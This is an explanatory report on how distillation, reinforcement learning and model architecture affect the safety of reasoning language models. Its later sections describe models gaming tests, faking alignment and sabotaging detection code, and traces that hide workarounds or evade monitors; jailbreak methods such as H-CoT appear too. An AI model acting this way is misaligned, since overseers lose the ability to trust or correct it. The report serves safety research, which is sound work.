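The two SFT models are s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, both trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The study doesn't give the source of their reasoning traces, but the models' developers name DeepSeek-R1 for both, with about 1,000 traces for s1.1 and 114,000 for OpenThinker. Both models are therefore distilled, and the study compares distillation with reinforcement learning even though it doesn't use those terms.

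### The result for each pair

The pooled figure for RLVR averages over very different models. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails before and after training.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.1 | 28.2 |
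| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

After RLVR, the rate of harmful answers rose in four of the six pairs. It fell only in the two that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that already gave harmful answers to most of the prompts and so had little room to get worse. Weighting the five prompt sets by size reproduces the published average change of −3.2 points across the six pairs. Without the two maths pairs, the average is a rise of about 2.4 points, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the maths model.

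Even that improvement may reflect less informative answers rather than more caution. In the REINFORCE++ version, the share of harmful answers fell by almost 25 points, but the classifier used to measure that share ignores vague and very short answers. The average harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The model also got worse at maths, with its MATH-500 score falling from 63.6% to 57.8%.

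Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the only starting model that received both reinforcement learning and distillation. Across all five prompt sets, its rate of harmful answers rose by about 4 points after RLVR, compared with 15 points in OpenThinker and 34 points in s1.1, the two distilled versions. Nearly all of the rise after RLVR is on BeaverTails, where the model gave 58 more harmful answers per thousand, too many to be chance. Reinforcement learning weakened this model's safety, but much less than distillation did. The number of distillation traces doesn't explain the size of the loss, because s1.1 learned from less than 1% as many traces as OpenThinker but lost more than twice as much.

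### How much each model learned

The RLVR version of the 32B model hardly improved at reasoning. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the starting model solved 4, the RLVR version 5, s1.1 16 and OpenThinker 18. On MATH-500, the starting model scored 81.6%, the RLVR version 82.2%, s1.1 91.6% and OpenThinker 93.2%. The RLVR version changed so little that it had little opportunity to lose its refusals.

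One reason may be that the training problems were too easy. According to the study's main text, Cho and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, though an appendix names the harder MATH training set instead. The 32B model already solved 95.5% of the GSM8K test. GRPO works by comparing a model's answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. DeepSeek's run on a 32B Qwen model shows that reinforcement learning can achieve much more than it did in this study, but DeepSeek published no safety results for that run.

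RLVR improved the 7B base model's reasoning and made it only slightly less safe. Its MATH-500 score rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, and its harmful answers across the five sets rose by under 3 points. But this was a base model, so the result doesn't show how well refusal training survives RLVR.

The test conditions may also have exaggerated the gap. Cho and colleagues don't say whether the classifiers read the distilled models' reasoning traces or only their final answers. Hiding the trace greatly improved R1's HarmBench score, so the choice could matter here too. They tested every model with a bare prompt that ended with an instruction to think step by step. They had trained their own RLVR models on that same prompt, which may have made those models' behaviour steadier.

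A fairer experiment would continue the RLVR model's training on harder problems until it matched s1.1 at maths, then compare the two models' refusals. It could also test s1.1 at intervals during training to measure how much safety it had lost when its maths had improved only as much as the RLVR model's.

### The mathematical argument

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to preserve safety. The objective they analyse has two parts:

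E[f(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here f is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the one π started from. The second term penalizes π for moving away from π_ref, measured with the same KL divergence used in the argument for ThinkSafe. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers treat every answer as following one of a limited number of paths. Each path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. The model that maximises the objective then chooses each path with probability

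p*(r) = p_ref(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that grows with its expected reward. It cannot introduce a path that the reference model never takes.

With w(r) as shorthand for exp(g(r)/β), the average change in safety is

E*[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w]

The covariance measures whether paths that earn more reward tend to be safer or less safe. The study states this result as an upper limit on the size of the change, but its proof shows that the size of the change equals that limit.

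Cho and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, a path's chance of earning the reward is independent of how safe it is. The covariance is then zero, so safety doesn't change. This assumption is plausible for a maths problem, where almost every path is safe. For a harmful prompt, the safe paths are mostly refusals and the unsafe ones mostly comply, so independence requires that the reward favour neither. This would hold if the reward were always zero outside maths and code, which is the case the researchers have in mind.

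A small example shows what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. Suppose that a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that complying earns 0.01 more reward on average, perhaps because one compliant answer in a hundred happens to pass the automatic check. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the relative weight of compliance by exp(0.1), or about 1.105:

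0.1 × 1.105 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.105) ≈ 0.11

The model hardly changes. With β = 0.001, however, the same tiny advantage gives a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and raises the probability of compliance above 0.999.

When independence fails, the study gives a second limit: the change in safety cannot exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between the trained model and the reference. In the example with β = 0.1, this limit is 0.03 and the actual change is 0.01. With β = 0.001, the limit is about 3, which adds no information because safety is a probability and can never change by more than 1.

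Developers use coefficients in this weak range. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1, and Cho and colleagues appear to have used 0.001 for their 32B model and 0.0001 for their 7B models. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't measure the total distance from the starting model. If training reached the optimum in each 400-step period, the factors would multiply. In the example with β = 0.1, five periods would raise the probability of compliance to about 0.15, compared with 0.11 after one.

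The models in the study kept most of their refusals despite such weak penalties, so the penalties were probably not the reason. The reward may have given compliance no advantage, or the researchers, who used early stopping, may have ended training long before the optimum.

A more basic problem with applying the theorem to refusals is that both parts of the objective are averages over the training prompts. If these are all maths problems, training computes neither a reward nor a penalty for a request for help making a bomb. Two models that gave identical answers to the maths problems would score the same even if one refused every harmful request and the other refused none. The effect on refusals then depends on how changes made for maths carry over to other prompts through the network's shared parameters, which the theorem doesn't model.

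The theorem would apply more directly if a developer mixed harmful prompts into the training and rewarded every answer to them equally. The penalty would then keep the model close to its original refusals. For ordinary RLVR on maths and code, evidence that the model stays safe has to come from experiments.

### Training on the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, propose instead that reinforcement learning does less damage because it trains a model on answers the model has just written itself. They trained four Llama and Qwen instruct models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They trained one version of each model by SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, which is a form of distillation, and another by GRPO.

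The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the task, and "loss" is the average fall on other tests. A negative loss means the average on those other tests rose slightly.

| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
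| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO produced more than twice the gain of SFT with no average loss on the other tests, so learning too little can't be the only reason a model trained by reinforcement learning keeps its other abilities. The results are weaker evidence about refusals, because the average combines two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, with maths and the remaining tasks. A loss of safety could be offset by gains elsewhere.

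Chen and colleagues also trained models without the KL penalty. These models forgot about as little as models trained with it, except for the Llama models on IFEval. This supports the suspicion that the penalty in the theorem isn't what protects a model from forgetting.

SFT can cause forgetting even without a teacher. When the researchers trained models on correct answers that the same models had written before training began, the models still forgot far more than they did under GRPO. When the Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing. How much a model forgets seems to depend on whether the answers come from its current version, which is never true of a teacher's answers.

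The proposed explanation is that SFT raises the probability of every example answer, including ones the model would almost never write, at the expense of its other behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives. The researchers illustrated this with a simulation in which one bell curve represented old behaviour and another represented new behaviour. When the simulated model could represent the two separately, learning the new behaviour by SFT reduced its overlap with the old by 12%, while reinforcement learning barely reduced it. When the model had to represent both with a single curve, reinforcement learning reduced the overlap slightly more than SFT did. The explanation therefore depends on a model representing its old and new behaviour separately.

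### Gentler supervised training

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that SFT causes so much forgetting in these comparisons because researchers train too aggressively. They repeated the Llama 8B experiment on MMLU, where SFT had caused the most forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update), SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no loss on other tasks.

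They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and measured nine older abilities, including resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful prompts. With settings chosen to balance learning and retention, the model gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost an average of 1.4 points on the older abilities. With the settings that gave the highest chemistry score, which developers tuning only for the new task would choose, the model gained another 2.2 points in chemistry but lost an average of another 7.1 points on the older abilities.

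Careful tuning didn't always work. On US bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while a method that trained the model on its own current answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Learning from a model's own answers therefore still has some advantage, but it is smaller and less consistent than Chen and colleagues found.

Scores fell mostly on tests where the model writes freely, including both safety tests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A developer who checks only multiple-choice benchmarks could therefore miss a drop in refusals. Neither the training loss nor the distance the parameters had moved predicted these drops. However, a developer doesn't need all nine tests, because Joshi and colleagues chose the same settings using only MMLU, a maths test and WildGuardTest.

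None of these experiments used long reasoning traces, which seem to do extra damage to refusals. DeepSeek gave its Llama 70B student the lowest learning rate of its six students, and that model still became less safe on several English tests. An even lower rate might have prevented this. Testing the idea on the s1.1 models would take little compute because their dataset is small.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning can remove refusals

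Yong and Bach found high rates of harmful answers in Nemotron and UniReason, both trained by reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict the small changes in Cho's models. Nemotron's weakness may come from the R1-distilled model it started from. UniReason started from a Qwen3 model, but Yong and Bach's list doesn't show whether it was the base or the instruct version. If it was the base version, it may have refused few harmful requests even before reinforcement learning.

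Reinforcement learning clearly makes a model more harmful when the reward itself favours harmful answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82%.

### Adding a reward for safety

*AlphaAlign* rewards a model for refusing prompts labelled harmful and instructs it to assess the safety of each request before answering. For a harmless prompt, the model loses reward if it refuses and earns extra if its answer is more helpful than its other attempts at the same prompt. A simple program detects refusals by looking for set phrases. The training data contains no example answers.

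The researchers compared this with SCoT, which distils safety reasoning into the same starting models. The table gives attack success rates on WildGuardTest and under PAIR, and the share of harmless requests each model answered, all in percent.

| Model | WildGuardTest | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 67.7 | 88.9 |
| with distilled safety reasoning | 9.4 | 8.6 | 74.9 |
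| with AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 4.6 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1 | 44.4 | 96.3 |
| with distilled safety reasoning | 2.5 | 0.2 | 89.4 |
| with AlphaAlign | 0.3 | 0.2 | 93.1 |

Both methods made the models much harder to jailbreak. Reinforcement learning caused less over-refusal, especially in the smaller model, where distillation made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The attack success rates may make AlphaAlign look safer than it is, because the tests first checked for refusals with the same phrase detector that supplied its training reward. Effects on other abilities varied. School-level maths scores rose in both Qwen models but fell by 8.3 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

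In another experiment, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B with only the safety reward, and it became safer than Alibaba's instruct version. Since nobody had shown the model examples of safety reasoning, it must have learned to recognise many harmful requests during pretraining. A developer who omits safety training therefore leaves this ability unused.

*AlphaAlign* shows that reinforcement learning can teach refusal, but it trained models for safety and helpfulness, not maths. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, combined safety and maths in a single GRPO run. They trained three models distilled from R1 on about 3,900 harmful and harmless prompts and 3,000 maths problems. For the harmful and harmless prompts, the reward required a safe answer, which also could not be a refusal if the prompt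 was harmless.

They also trained the same students with SFT on STAR-1, the dataset of reasoned refusals that Yong and Bach used. The table shows attack success on Fortress, a set of jailbreaks not used in training for either method, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Student and test | Before | SFT on STAR-1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Fortress | 39.0 | 33.2 | 21.4 |
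| Llama 8B, Fortress | 51.2 | 26.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 14B, Fortress | 52.6 | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 7B, XSTest answered | 90.8 | 77.2 | 93.6 |
| Llama 8B, XSTest answered | 96.0 | 86.8 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 14B, XSTest answered | 95.6 | 94.0 | 99.2 |

GRPO made all three students safer than SFT did and also reduced over-refusal. Part of the advantage probably comes from the data, because the GRPO run included prompts from WildJailbreak, whereas STAR-1, the SFT dataset, contains only plain requests. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models safer with less damage to their reasoning than SFT does, and that the results of SFT depend heavily on the dataset.

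The two Qwen students stayed within two points of their earlier MATH scores. The Llama student's score fell by 3.4 points, and it solved five fewer AIME problems, even with sixteen attempts at each. So including maths problems didn't fully protect its reasoning.

GRPO barely weakened one attack, H-CoT, which succeeded every time beforehand and 94% to 96% of the time afterwards. This attack gives the model reasoning written as though the decision to comply had already been made, much like the imitation reasoning that worked well against the Llama 70B student. Zhang and colleagues reduced H-CoT's success rate to between 38% and 64% by first training the students to judge whether their own answers were safe, using critiques written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as examples. They scored only final answers, so harmful material could be more common in the reasoning traces than these figures suggest.

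The experiment has no version trained on the maths problems alone. That version would show whether maths worked against the safety reward or had no effect on it, a question that Cho's comparison does not answer for models that learn a lot.

*AlphaAlign* produced its improvements in fewer than 200 steps, which also suggests that R1's 400 steps with a safety reward may have been enough. However, *AlphaAlign* used far smaller models and a reward devoted to safety and helpfulness.

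## Reasoning trained without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, without worked solutions from people or traces from a teacher model. Unlike many of the models in the RLVR comparisons, R1-Zero had not learned to refuse before its reasoning training began, so it shows what a model learns when the only training after pretraining is a reward for correct answers.

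DeepSeek left out the examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### What the rewards cover

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward is the usual RLVR check on the final answer or code. The format reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between a pair of markers. DeepSeek placed no other limits on the trace because it wanted to observe how the reasoning developed.

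The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the GRPO algorithm turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

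R1-Zero was trained on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, programming and logic problems. Refusing one of these problems earns no accuracy reward, so training makes such refusals rarer. If DeepSeek had added a request for bomb-making instructions, a refusal and a full set of instructions would both have scored zero for accuracy, because there would have been no reference answer to match. If all 16 answers also followed the format, their rewards would have been identical, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

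The model doesn't learn legible reasoning from the rewards either, because a clear derivation and a jumble of half-sentences receive the same reward if they end in the same number. Only the KL penalty pulled the traces back towards ordinary text, and it was as weak as the one DeepSeek used for R1. DeepSeek also updated the reference model about 25 times during the run, so the penalty soon measured only how far the model had drifted from its own recent style.

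### No published safety test

DeepSeek's safety report covers V3 and R1 but not R1-Zero, and there seems to be no independent test of R1-Zero's refusals or its resistance to jailbreaks. R1-Zero probably refuses little, since its base model had no refusal training and the rewards added none, but this is a guess. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* found that RLVR had little effect on refusal, but it mostly studied models that already refused many requests, so the result may not apply to R1-Zero.

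R1-Zero's other scores give some indirect evidence. The table compares it with its base model and with the two finished models.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | R1-Zero | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | – | 24.7 | 70.0 | 87.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | – | 75.8 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024 (competition maths) | – | 88.1 | 43.2 | 78.8 |

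R1-Zero beat both finished models at science and competition maths, but scored 12 points lower than its base model at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems seems to have damaged at least one behaviour that the rewards didn't measure. It could also have reduced refusals, although a base model rarely refuses requests in the first place.

R1-Zero could have learned to refuse without demonstrations. In *AlphaAlign*, a small base model trained with only a safety reward began to recognise harmful content early in training. It refused fewer and fewer harmless prompts as training continued, so it was also learning to tell them from harmful ones. R1-Zero is far larger, but that is unlikely to make it worse at recognising harm. However, its training included no reward for safety, which DeepSeek introduced only in the last stage of R1's training.

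### Mixed languages in the reasoning trace

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some combined English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek suggests this happened because V3-Base had learned mostly from text in those two languages and no reward discouraged switching. The text after the trace gave only the final result, so it was little help to a reader. Before DeepSeek could use R1-Zero's work as training data for R1, it had to use V3 to write out proper solutions.

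For R1, DeepSeek introduced a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words in the trace

A trace with 900 of its 1,000 words in the intended language scores 0.9 for language consistency. DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards. If correctness and consistency are weighted equally, a correct answer gets 1.5 when half the trace's words are in the intended language, while a wrong answer gets 1 when all of them are. The model therefore had an incentive to keep to one language, but a stronger incentive to answer correctly.

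DeepSeek tested this reward by running reinforcement learning on its Qwen 7B student with and without it. The consistency of the traces stayed stable with the reward and declined steadily without it. Maths performance was about the same in both versions, and programming performance was slightly lower with the reward.

This is a proper paired comparison. The 7B student had already seen plenty of readable reasoning in hundreds of thousands of filtered traces, but its language consistency still declined. A lack of demonstrations is therefore not needed to explain R1-Zero's language mixing. Reinforcement learning can weaken a habit that the reward doesn't maintain, much as training on reasoning examples weakened the s1.1 models' refusals. In both cases, a small addition to the training prevented most of the damage.

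The reward did not make R1's reasoning fully readable. When DeepSeek collected traces for the next stage, it still found some of them chaotic, and it filtered out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The finished R1 may also reason in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

Making the reasoning readable also lowered performance somewhat, at least at first. After DeepSeek trained the base model on its small set of readable examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the size of the dataset, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. But R1 never matched R1-Zero on GPQA or CNMO. The two models also differ in several other stages of training, so readability may not be the cause. Still, a developer who cares only about benchmark scores has little reason to make reasoning traces readable.

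### Why monitors need the trace

Developers increasingly use a second language model, called a monitor, to look for misbehaviour in what a model writes and does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how access to the model's reasoning trace helps a monitor. A monitor that sees only a model's actions can catch it deleting files or disabling a security control. It has much more trouble detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly at a task, because the result looks like a genuine failure. The trace may show whether the model was trying to do well.

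Mixed languages are a fairly small obstacle to this kind of monitoring. DeepSeek had V3 translate R1-Zero's traces into the language of the question, so a bilingual model can apparently follow them, though a person who reads only one of the languages has more trouble. Reasons left out of the traces are a bigger problem for human and model readers alike, and counting English and Chinese words cannot detect these omissions.

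If training penalises a model for writing a harmful plan in its trace, the model may learn to omit the plan and still carry it out. The language reward carries relatively little of this risk because it depends only on which language the trace uses. R1's later safety reward is more exposed because it scored the trace as well as the answer. DeepSeek did not report a test of whether this reward made R1's traces less candid.

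### Reward hacking

Monitors are also used to detect reward hacking. DeepSeek gives an example from the training of R1, not R1-Zero, in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The helpfulness reward came from a model trained on V3's judgements of which answer in each pair was better.

A reward model like this only approximates what people want. For instance, it may score long answers slightly too high. DeepSeek anticipated that error and kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well only because of an error nobody anticipated. The longer training runs, the more of the rise in score can come from such errors.

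DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning problems for this reason. A program that compares a number with a reference answer doesn't give higher scores for length or confident wording, and extra training can't make a wrong number match. DeepSeek also wanted to save the considerable computing power needed to retrain neural reward models, so a shortage of chips favours rule-based rewards as well.

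Models can still exploit rule-based rewards, because any response that passes the check earns the reward. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions each had four to eight options, so a random guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning the full reward, whatever the trace contained. Programming tasks leave more room for exploitation, because a program can pass incomplete tests without solving the general problem.

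For one large set of programming problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model generate test cases. It discarded tests that correct human submissions failed, and kept those that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions. Tests chosen this way catch the errors that human programmers make. They may miss a trick that no human programmer had tried, and the model has many chances to find one because it makes an enormous number of attempts during reinforcement learning.

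### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. They then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these methods.

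The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it became worse on a range of tests unrelated to cheating on code. It also did two things nobody had trained it to do. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims in half of its responses. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

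Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Three other measures were effective: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that a model which cheats against its instructions comes to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and permission removes the association.

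The experiment varied whether the model learned to cheat and how the training prompt described cheating, but not how many human demonstrations the model had seen. The researchers also gave the model information on how to cheat, so the results do not show how often a model trained like R1-Zero would discover these methods itself. They do show that a faulty check on code can affect behaviour well outside programming. A developer who relies on automatic checks because human examples are expensive should therefore spend some of the savings on making those checks hard to cheat.

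### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

R1-Zero's reasoning was long and hard to follow. OpenAI reported a different loss of legibility in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely deployed model. It found a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from Astra's reasoning traces compared with those of earlier models. The concern therefore also applies to developers with plenty of computing power, such as OpenAI.

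To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra tasks and asked a monitor questions about what Astra had done. In some tasks, for example, OpenAI inserted a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had changed Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to tell whether Astra was gaming a reward. OpenAI repeated the tests with the monitor seeing only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything, and compared the results with those for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

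Astra was harder to monitor from its trace at most trace lengths, and generally also when the monitor saw everything, but it was easier to monitor from its actions alone. Some of that advantage is less reassuring than it sounds. In one sabotage test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them in a more conspicuous place.

Most of the loss came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, including a larger number that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed for longer traces and largely closed in several tests, but it remained in two. In those two, OpenAI's intervention changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that looked unrelated to the intervention.

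On programming tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workarounds as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra was also better at it than Sol, though Astra showed no sign of hiding reasoning that a task required.

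The cause is uncertain. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so it has less need for a trace. Its ability to control the wording of its traces increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the traces. Shorter traces also take less compute to generate, so even a developer with plenty of chips has a reason to want them.

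Although Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resisted jailbreaks better and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in simulated programming work (34 compared with 73, in about 54,000 tasks). A monitor produced those flags, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that it missed. But this probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because flags at this level cover actions such as deleting data without permission, which a monitor can often recognise without seeing the model's reasoning. A monitor would be more likely to miss subtle sandbagging.

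According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers had already called reading a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way of overseeing it. Critics now worry about Astra's architecture as well. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that competitors would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, and OpenAI is confident that it did not cause the increase in control over the traces. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

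## Mixture-of-experts models and where refusal is located

Astra's looped layers raise the possibility that a network's design, as well as its training, affects safety. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs, which are far more common, raise the same possibility. An MoE model might refuse fewer harmful requests than a comparable dense model. Its refusals might also depend on fewer parameters, which would make them easier to break. These concerns need separate evidence, because even if a model refuses as often as any other, its refusals could still be easy to break. Comparing R1 with V3 can't test either concern, because both models have the same MoE architecture.

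### How an MoE layer works

Each layer of an ordinary language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts. Every token still passes through the same attention parameters.

The router gives each expert a score, based on the activations for the current token. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest weights, multiplies each one's output by its weight, and adds up the results. In the form given by Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, with slightly different symbols, the output is

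y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the largest pᵢ

where x is the token's activations, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is its weight.

Suppose that a layer has four experts, that k = 2, and that the router's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The weights are then about 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03. The layer runs experts 1 and 2 and produces

y = 0.57 · E₁(x) + 0.21 · E₂(x)

Experts 3 and 4 do no work for this token. (Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27.)

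If later training raised the third score from 0.9 to 1.1, expert 3 would replace expert 2, and expert 2 would no longer contribute to the output. A slight shift in the scores could therefore remove an expert that was important for refusing. A dense layer doesn't select experts, so a small change in its input usually causes only a small change in its output. This difference is the main reason to suspect that MoE models are more fragile.

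In each MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3, the router chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token, or about 3%, and one additional shared expert processes every token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes MoE models with 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active for each token, and no shared experts. The smaller of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers, so a token passes through 384 of its 6,144 experts. Shared experts might make refusals more robust, since a change in routing can't bypass those experts.

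### Whether MoE models refuse less

There seems to be no published controlled comparison of refusals in dense and MoE models. It would require a developer to train one model of each kind on the same text, give both the same refusal training, and test them on the same prompts. Pretraining two models is expensive. A cheaper version would start from one dense model, turn a copy of it into an MoE by duplicating its feed-forward networks, and give both the same further training.

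The closest available evidence comes from two models that Alibaba released in the same generation, the dense Qwen3.5-27B and the MoE Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested both while developing a method for making refusals more supportive. It tested them with no system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and again with one that asked for supportive refusals. The table gives the results as percentages.

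| Measure | Dense | MoE | Dense, supportive prompt | MoE, supportive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 17.1 | 17.9 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Same requests reworded, answered | 25.4 | 26.9 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| Harmful requests refused (XSTest) | 59.0 | 59.5 | 78.5 | 67.0 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 13.2 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 27.6 |

Without a system prompt, the two models refused almost equally often. They differed by about three of the 403 plain SorryBench requests and one of the 200 harmful XSTest requests. The MoE model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, roughly a ninth as many as the dense one, and this saving did not visibly reduce refusals.

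The supportive prompt produced one larger gap, of 23 harmful XSTest requests, because it made the dense model refuse many more of them and helped the MoE model less. But the prompt improved the MoE model's score on the reworded SorryBench requests more than the dense model's, so the MoE model wasn't generally less responsive to it. The MoE model also answered 12.9% of requests written in a simple cipher, compared with 4.7% for the dense model. It may refuse less readily, or it may be better at decoding the cipher.

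Barmina and colleagues ran the MoE model to check that their method worked on a second architecture. The comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in total size and Alibaba may have trained them differently. Better safety training could therefore have made up for a small loss from the MoE design, leaving the scores similar. But the scores don't support the idea that MoE models refuse much less.

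Results vary widely when the models compared are less closely matched. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. An MoE model refused 99% of plain harmful requests, while three dense models refused 60% to 80%. The researchers call the MoE model the most strongly aligned in their tests, so its safety training may explain the gap.

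In the 32-model survey by Li and colleagues, the three safest models were two gpt-oss models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, all MoE models that reason before answering. However, GLM-4.5-Air, also an MoE, was less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small dense model released a year earlier. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and training matter more than size or architecture, although a survey of finished models can't properly separate these factors. The survey does show that an MoE model can refuse well.

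### Whether particular experts handle refusal

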